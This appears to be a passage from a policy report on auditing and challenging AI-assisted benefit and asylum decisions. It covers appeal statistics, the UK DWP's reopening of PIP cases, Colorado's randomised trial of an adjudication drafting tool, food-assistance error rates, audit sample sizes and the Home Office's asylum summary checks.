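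Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them reach a hearing, and 65 win. Even if the tribunal is always right, those results don't show how many of the other 900 refusals were wrong. The agency's error rate could be anywhere from 6.5%, if all 900 were correct, to 96.5%, if all 900 were wrong.

The people who appeal may have stronger cases, which would make the unchallenged refusals more reliable. But some people give up for reasons unrelated to the strength of their claim. In DWP's interviews, some of those who did not ask for a review were satisfied with their award, but others were exhausted or thought a challenge would change nothing. The department's 37 interviews were too few to estimate the size of each group. A successful appeal also does not prove that the first official made a mistake, because the tribunal may have heard new evidence.

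Landau and colleagues recommend monitoring challenges, since a high number may reveal a flaw in the system. A low number is weaker evidence that the system works. Robodebt ran for years while tribunals saw hardly any of its cases. If the notice does not show what a model left out, fewer people will appeal and the system may look more accurate than it is. To estimate the errors in cases that are not appealed, an agency has to audit a random sample of them.

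### Reopening similar cases

If Joan wins, the agency should ask who else the model has harmed in the same way. A long exercise in the UK shows how an agency can look for such people without waiting for them to complain.

In July 2019, the UK Supreme Court ruled in MM that DWP had taken too narrow a view of the help some disabled people need to deal with others face to face. The department began rechecking past PIP claims in September 2021 and finished in November 2025. It reviewed 350,000 cases and made 48,000 payments totalling £270 million, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). That is about one payment for every seven cases, with an average payment of roughly £5,600.

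DWP used two methods, described in its *PIP administrative exercise for MM* (2026). It identified about 326,000 people likely to benefit and checked their cases itself. It wrote to another 275,000, who could benefit only from a narrower part of the ruling, and invited them to get in touch. About 4,800 of them, or 1.7%, asked for a review.

The low response may not have cost many people money. In the second group, the department also checked about 31,000 cases of people who were terminally ill or had recently died. Only about 220 payments came from those checks and the 4,800 requests combined. If the people who did not reply were owed money at the same rate, about 1,700 of them would have missed out. But the exercise shows that an agency cannot rely on letters to find everyone it owes.

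DWP could look for a particular score in each claim to find others that might be affected. A language model's errors are less consistent, so running the old model again would not reliably identify the other people it harmed.

The agency should therefore search other decisions for the same type of error. In Joan's case, the error is a statement that the claimant never reported a problem, although the file contains a report. Suppose the same model version helped to prepare 6,000 refusals of people who had quit, and 1,400 of those refusals say the claimant never reported a problem. Software, including a different model, searches the original files for contrary evidence and flags 300 cases. Officials read all 300 and find 90 wrong refusals.

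They must also check some of the 1,100 cases that the software did not flag. Suppose they read 200 of these, chosen at random, and find 6 wrong. At that rate, about 27 of the 900 unread files are also wrong refusals, although with such a small sample the number could plausibly be from 10 to nearly 60. At 30 minutes a file and $50 an hour, reading the rest would cost $22,500, or about $830 for each wrong refusal found, and the agency should probably read them all. It should also check some of the other 4,600 refusals, because an omission may have affected the outcome without producing a false statement.

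If the agency did not save the model version or its outputs, it may have to reopen every refusal from the period. It should then start with the people likely to have suffered most, as DWP did with terminally ill claimants.

People should make the new decisions from the original evidence, and nobody should lose money because the agency reopened their case. Ministers told the UK Parliament in 2023 that a case manager had carried out every MM review so far and that the exercise should not have reduced anyone's PIP. The new decisions can also be wrong, so claimants need a right to challenge them too. DWP changed about 390 of its MM review decisions after claimants disputed them, and paid those claimants another £2.8 million.

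### Whether agencies can afford this

Agencies that handle thousands of claims may object that disclosure and fresh decisions cost too much. The earlier example of an agency that refuses 10,000 claims a year, 800 of them wrongly, gives a rough idea of the cost. The agency's software can attach the model's summary and draft to each notice. If staff spend five minutes checking each summary and draft for other people's private details, at $50 an hour, the checks would add about $42,000 a year.

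Suppose one in five people asks for a fresh decision, as with first decisions on PIP, and each decision takes 90 minutes. The 2,000 fresh decisions would cost $150,000. If 16% of them changed the result, the agency would correct 320 refusals at about $600 each, including the cost of disclosure. Clearer notices might double the requests and attract weaker cases. If 10% of 4,000 requests succeeded, the agency would correct 400 refusals at about $850 each. Both figures are well below the $5,000 lost by a wrongly refused person who never appealed in the earlier example. They exclude the cost of building the record system, and a surge in challenges written with chatbots could raise the total further.

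Reopening past cases is harder to justify when few people would benefit. DWP's *PIP administrative exercise completion statistics for LB MAM and LB DAT decisions* reports that staff reviewed about 44,000 cases under a ruling known as LB and made fewer than 100 payments. Reviewing a random sample first could show whether a full review is worthwhile. DWP had reviewed about 990,000 cases under another ruling by November 2022, according to UK Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment (PIP) Update* (2022), so a large number of cases is not alone a good reason to refuse a full review.

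Payments during a challenge may cost more than the staff time, because some people will lose and be unable to repay the money. An agency could limit this cost by continuing only the benefits a person already receives and, where the law allows, making hardship payments on new claims. Pausing debt collection costs much less, because the agency can still collect the money later if it proves the debt is real.

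If an agency still cannot pay for fresh decisions, it should not let a model draft refusals. Landau and colleagues recommend that every such system have an "off-ramp", a way to stop using it if it turns out that people cannot challenge its results. For Joan's agency, that would mean keeping enough trained adjudicators to write refusals without the model.

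## Testing before use and auditing afterwards

Appeals correct mistakes one at a time, and only for people who complain. Ho and colleagues argue that an agency must also measure how often its decisions are wrong, and that due process already requires this.

### Why appeals cannot police mass decisions

Their argument starts from the *Mathews* factors, which neither an agency nor a court can weigh without a measured error rate.

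Lawsuits rarely make up for missing tests and audits. In the federal case over Michigan's fraud system, claimants could not sue as a group because their losses differed too much, and only four plaintiffs remained. In 2023 an appeals court held that the agency's supervisors were immune, largely because those four had received notices and had chances to appeal. The case did not address the more useful questions of how the agency could have designed a better system or supervised its contractors. A state court ruled in 2022 that Michigan's use of untested automated decisions violated the state constitution, but the agency had stopped making them seven years earlier.

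Missouri's food-assistance agency had a similar problem without any automation. It denied people benefits for missing interviews that it had too few staff to conduct. In 2024 a judge ordered the agency to measure and report its telephone waiting times and the share of denials caused by missed interviews. Ho and colleagues want more orders of this kind, in which a court specifies what the agency must measure and lets the agency decide how to improve.

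They concede that no existing law expressly requires an agency to compare AI with its human staff. They also accept as fair the complaint from agencies that a testing rule for AI alone would favour a bad manual process that nobody tests. In response, they propose matching the testing to the stakes, allowing small pilots with a fallback, and letting an agency without a human baseline measure one during the pilot.

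Testing a model once is not enough. During the pandemic, Wisconsin used a machine-learning model to release unemployment claims that its system had put on hold. A senior official later said that the model "made no mistakes", but state auditors projected weekly error rates of between 5.5% and 26.8% over its six months of use. The agency had tested the model only at the start. It rejected the auditors' call for continuing tests, apparently because it thought they wanted the model retrained, which testing does not require.

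### What a good average does not excuse

Suppose a state's old process wrongly refuses 800 of every 10,000 applicants, and a new one that uses a model wrongly refuses 500. The state should probably adopt the new process. But if the old process would have refused only 300 of those 500 people, the new one wrongly refuses 200 people whom the old one would have paid. The lower error rate does not justify refusing any of them, because the law entitles each person to the benefit, not just to a good chance of receiving it.

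Mashaw's criticism that the *Mathews* test neglects dignity therefore applies to evaluation too. Ho and colleagues agree that agencies should measure more than accuracy, and suggest surveys and focus groups on whether claimants find a program clear and accessible. But surveys also produce averages. An agency needs both evaluation, which can find faults that nobody has complained about, and appeals, which can correct what happened to one person. It should never use its overall accuracy as evidence in an individual case. If Joan Pruitt says that a summary left out her email, it is irrelevant that 98% of summaries are sound.

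### Colorado's randomised trial

Magesh and colleagues ran an unusually careful test of their tool for drafting fact-finding questions. Claimants' data could not leave the agency's secure computers, so the researchers used a small open model, Llama 3 8B. They trained it on 46,000 examples based on the work of experienced adjudicators.

Eight adjudicators worked on 200 old claims from people who had quit their jobs. Each claim went to four of them, two with the tool and two without. Each adjudicator used the tool in alternate weeks, so the researchers could compare that person's work with and without it. The adjudicators produced 788 drafts. Six reviewers from the agency's quality team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the one from each pair that they would rather send.

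All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Half thought it saved time, but the average saving was four seconds, which could easily be chance. They finished some simple claims faster, but on complex ones editing cancelled out the gain. Drafts written with the tool were slightly longer, at 4.3 questions instead of 3.8.

| First draft | Second draft | Reviewers' preference | Pairs |
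|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Questions the agency originally sent | First 54%, second 31% | 90 |
| Unaided adjudicator in the trial | Questions the agency originally sent | First 56%, second 26% | 105 |
| Adjudicator with the tool | Unaided adjudicator in the trial | No clear difference | 750 |
| Adjudicator with the tool | Model alone | First, clearly | 202 |

In Colorado's trial, staff who worked without the model did better than the old files by at least as much as the model's drafts did. The model's lead over the old files is also less certain than theirs, because with only 90 pairs, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Without this control group, the staff survey and the comparison with old files would both have seemed good reasons to adopt the tool.

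Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for why everyone in the trial did so well. The agency chose the participants, who may have been more expert than the staff who first handled the claims. The participants also worked without a backlog, on a screen that put the relevant information in one place. Finally, people often take more care when they know someone is studying them, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect.

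The right decision depends on which explanation is correct. If the participants were unusually expert, the tool might still help new staff. If the screen and the lack of pressure explain the result, the agency could improve its work without a model. If people took more care than usual because they were in a trial, their unaided work will get worse afterwards, and the tool might then have an advantage that the trial could not detect.

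Some evidence suggests that the tool helps weaker performers. Two adjudicators said it often suggested topics they would have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with the tool, and the gap between them and their colleagues disappeared. But a result from two people justifies only a trial with trainees, not yet buying the tool for them. Magesh and colleagues also suggest that the model alone performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions, although their reviewers preferred the unaided adjudicators' drafts to the model's.

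With eight adjudicators, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. It also did not measure whether better questions led to better decisions, and it used Llama 3 8B, which is much weaker than current models. An agency considering a current model should run its own comparison during normal work. It could randomly assign some claims to staff with the tool, some to staff with only the improved screen, and the rest to staff working as before. The last group would show how staff handle claims without the tool, in the same office and under the same pressure.

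### Measuring human performance

A human baseline also depends on what the agency measures. Ho and colleagues trace decades of figures for the telephone help line of the IRS, the US tax authority. In 1978, a small test by Congress's auditors found 87% of answers correct and an average wait of one minute. In 1987, the auditors found 38% of answers wrong or incomplete. The service may not have become that much worse, because the auditors had improved their questions and sampling over the decade.

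By 2008 the error rate had fallen to 9%, but callers waited longer. The IRS had set itself a target under which nearly three in ten calls would not get through and the rest would wait almost 12 minutes. If it only just met that target, about 64 of every 100 callers would have received a correct answer:

70 × 0.91 = 64

If every call had got through, the figure at the 1987 error rate would have been 62. An agency that reported only accuracy would have claimed a very large improvement.

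In 1989 the IRS also piloted software that prompted staff with questions to ask callers. Early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy, but the auditors objected that the IRS had not checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused further money until the IRS had done more testing.

People may ask a chatbot and a help line different things, so an agency should compare their answers to similar questions. A chatbot may also reach people who would never have called. Suppose a help line takes 10,000 calls and gives 1,000 wrong answers, while a chatbot serves 15,000 people and gives 1,800. The chatbot has a higher error rate and misleads 800 more people, but it also gives 4,200 more correct answers. Whether the chatbot is an improvement depends on what the extra 5,000 people would have done without it, and on how many of the wrong answers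 tell eligible people not to apply.

People often misread the baseline error rate for food assistance. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports errors in 44.5% of the cases in which states refused, suspended or ended a household's benefits in 2023. That figure includes faults in notices, procedures and timing as well as wrong decisions. New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* explains that reviewers count a case as an error if the notice is unclear, even when the refusal was correct.

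| Fault | Share of cases, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 17% |
| Inaccurate notice | 18% |
| Notice not specific, clear or understandable | 15% |
| Notice never sent | 7% |
| Decision made late | 13% |

A case can have several of these faults. Magesh and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write that 44% of food-assistance refusals are incorrect. FRAC (2026), an American anti-hunger group, makes a similar mistake when it treats a rate above 50% as proof that a state wrongly refused or cut off more than half of eligible people.

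The mistake matters when an agency buys software. A supplier's model that gets 25% of refusals wrong is worse than staff who got 17% of decisions wrong, but it looks far better if it is compared with their 44.5% error rate. Notices need a separate test, because an unclear notice may leave a person unable to challenge a refusal, whether or not the refusal was correct.

Even the 17% leaves out some people who lost benefits they were due. FRAC points out that if an applicant is refused because they could not reach a caseworker for an interview, the state records the refusal as proper. In 2024 the combined rate was 43.8% nationally but ranged from 7% in South Dakota to 82% in Georgia, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). Each state therefore needs its own baseline.

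A separate measure, the payment error rate, covers households that receive the wrong amount. It was 10.62% in 2025, according to USDA. FRAC notes that a state could reduce this rate to zero by refusing everyone. From 2027, states with higher payment error rates may have to pay between 5% and 15% of benefit costs, but they face no similar charge for wrongful refusals. A state that judged a model only by payment errors could choose one that refuses too many people.

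### How many cases to check

An audit of 100 cases may sound thorough, but it has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of missing a 2% error rate entirely. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, an auditor needs a sample large enough that a model with a 1% rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing without an error:

0.99ⁿ < 0.05, so *n* = 299

To show with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below 1%, an auditor has to check about 300 cases and find no errors. If the auditor finds one error, the sample has to grow to about 475. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% would get through 300 cases without an error only 22% of the time. A larger sample that allows a few errors is less likely to fail a good model.

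Comparing two error rates takes many more cases. Suppose summaries are faulty for 9% of claimants interviewed in English and 12% of those interviewed through an interpreter. Auditors usually want no more than a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and at least an 80% chance of detecting one that does. Statisticians combine those two requirements into a multiplier of 7.85, and the number of cases needed in each group is:

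7.85 × (0.09 × 0.91 + 0.12 × 0.88) ÷ (0.12 − 0.09)² = about 1,635

The products in the first bracket measure how much each group's result varies by chance. The gap between the rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

| Error rates to tell apart | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 9% and 10% | About 13,500 |
| 9% and 12% | About 1,635 |
| 9% and 15% | About 457 |
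| 9% and 20% | About 157 |

A report of "no significant difference between groups" means little unless it also gives the size of each group. Magesh and colleagues deliberately included claimants of different races, genders and preferred languages, but their sample of 200 claims, once divided into these groups, could reveal only very large differences.

### Finding errors that affect one group

Auditors who check a random sample of claims could easily miss a failure that is much more common in one small group. Suppose an agency handles 10,000 claims a year, 200 of them from Somali speakers, and summaries are faulty in 25% of the Somali speakers' claims and 5% of the rest. A random sample of 500 would contain about ten claims from Somali speakers, and there is a 24% chance that auditors would find no more than one faulty summary among them.

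The agency should instead check all 200 Somali speakers' claims and a random 300 of the others. It would find about 50 faulty summaries in the first group and 15 in the second. It must then weight the results, because 65 faults in 500 files would suggest an overall rate of 13%. The true figure is:

(200 × 0.25 + 9,800 × 0.05) ÷ 10,000 = 5.4%

People with disabilities are harder to sample because a claim file may not record a disability, or may record only a diagnosis. A transcript of someone with a brain injury might contain short answers in a confused order, which a model could summarise badly. The agency can ask claimants whether they have difficulty communicating, sample on that basis, and limit who sees the answers. It should also deliberately include cases involving rare conditions. Arkansas's algorithm mishandled cerebral palsy, and a random sample of everyone receiving home care might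 have included very few people with it.

Some groups are too small for any sample to reveal a modest difference. For these groups, the agency can prepare versions of a file that differ only in the language of the interview or the way the person speaks, and compare the model's summaries. Real interviews vary in more ways than invented ones, so these tests supplement checks of real claims.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If an agency tests 20 groups separately and each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The agency should confirm an alarm on new cases before drawing a conclusion, and give the files of claimants in that group extra checks in the meantime.

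### The 0.3% of asylum summaries

The UK Home Office checked 203 asylum summaries between April and July 2026, about 0.3% of Open Rights Group's estimated total. These checks were enough to show that the tool had a serious problem. The small percentage is not their main weakness, because a random sample of 203 from 70,000 measures the overall failure rate almost as precisely as 203 from 7,000.

The sample was too small to show who was affected. If 5% of claimants spoke a particular language, the sample would contain about ten of their summaries. Even if all ten passed, the true failure rate for that language could be as high as 26%.

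The marking standard was weaker still. The Slow AI reports that, according to the Home Office, a summary fails on its specialists' marking form if it is not useful for getting oriented in the case or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. The specialists also score relevance, which includes whether the summary leaves out the most important facts, but a poor relevance score cannot make it fail. The invented summary of Elias's interview, which omitted the police visits to his house, might therefore pass.

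The published counts are also incomplete. Of the 203 summaries, 139 passed and 45 failed, leaving 19 without a stated result. A second review covered 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, and 30 of them failed again. This suggests that the 15% calculated by Open Rights Group is close to the share of confirmed failures, though only under a standard that allows omissions.

The Home Office could check many more summaries and still save time. If the tool saves 23 minutes on each of 70,000 cases, it saves about 26,800 hours in four months. Checking 1,000 summaries against their transcripts, at 90 minutes each, would take 1,500 hours, or less than 6% of that saving.

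### A cycle of tests and audits

An agency should set its standard before it sees any results, because it is easy to find a reason to accept a disappointing figure after paying for the software. The standard should specify the error, the number of cases to check and what the agency will do in response to each result. For example, an agency might allow a summariser to leave out a decisive fact in no more than 2% of summaries, and check 1,000 of them.

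| Summaries missing a decisive fact | Before launch | Once in use |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or fewer | Launch | Continue |
| 13 to 28 | Do not launch | Check more cases and look for the cause |
| 29 or more | Do not launch | Suspend |

A tool that misses decisive facts exactly 2% of the time has less than a 5% chance of making 12 or fewer misses, so a tool that passes is probably within the limit. The same tool would reach 29 misses only about 3% of the time, so bad luck alone would seldom lead to suspension. A tool with a true miss rate of 4% would reach 29 about 97% of the time.

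The agency should give its staff the same test. If adjudicators who read the whole file miss decisive facts in 4% of cases, withdrawing a tool that misses them in 3% could make decisions worse. The agency would then have to improve both the tool and the adjudicators' work because, as Missouri's experience suggests, a model's errors don't become lawful just because staff also perform poorly.

**Retesting after a change.** The agency should repeat the test when the supplier changes the model, when anyone edits the model's instructions or the documents it searches, and when the law changes. Even a small edit, such as adding "keep the summary under 300 words", may make the model start dropping exactly the passing remarks that Elias's claim depends on. Comparing the old and new versions on the same files takes far fewer cases than testing each version on different files. Suppose both versions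 summarise the same 500 files. In 30 of them only the new version misses a decisive fact, and in 12 only the old one does. If the versions were equally good, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so the agency should reject the update.

Some of the test files should be new each time and hidden from the developers, who might otherwise adjust the tool until it passes on familiar cases. When the law changes, staff must correct the expected answers, or the test will count answers based on the old rule as correct. Even if the law and the tool have not changed, the agency should test at fixed intervals, because claimants' circumstances and the way they write change.

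Ho and colleagues describe White House purchasing guidance that encourages federal agencies to require suppliers to return to an earlier version of a model when a new one performs below standard. State agencies can put the same term in their contracts. This term helps only while the earlier version is still available. Once OpenAI retires the Home Office's current model, the department will need a tested replacement or staff who can work without a model.

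Outside auditors should choose the cases themselves and see the original evidence, the model's instructions and output, and the final decision. Their disagreements with the agency can lead to better tests. The IRS complained that Congress's auditors asked its help line unrepresentative questions, so in 1988 it created its own programme of test calls. The auditors checked that programme the following year and found it reliable. The IRS now reviews a random sample of recorded calls, which is a larger and more realistic test than the auditors could have run alone.

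The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit. It says the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration", according to The Slow AI. That could justify delaying an audit of a small pilot, but Open Rights Group reports that the department uses the tools in every asylum decision. Bot Mutiny reports that the borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's topics.

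A public register should state what each tool does, which model it uses and who is responsible for it. The UK already has such a register, and its courts service, prosecution service and schools inspectorate have listed their summarising tools. The Home Office has listed only a system for visitor visas and says it is completing the other records retrospectively. Agencies should also publish each test's marking form, sample size, results by group and failures. Without the marking form, a reader of the Home Office's figures would not know that a summary could omit the most important facts and still pass.

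Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both asylum tools and commission an independent evaluation of their accuracy in live use. Until that evaluation is complete, the department should at least return to the pilot's practice of checking every summary before a decision-maker sees it.

An agency should also decide in advance who can suspend a tool, and that person should not be the manager whose targets depend on the tool. Some failures, such as an invented legal rule in a signed refusal or a fault concentrated in one language, should trigger suspension without waiting for 1,000 checks. If the fault affects only one language, the agency can withdraw the tool for claims in that language and keep using it for others. It should then hold any unissued refusals that relied on the tool, have staff decide those claims from the original evidence, and search past decisions for the same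 error.
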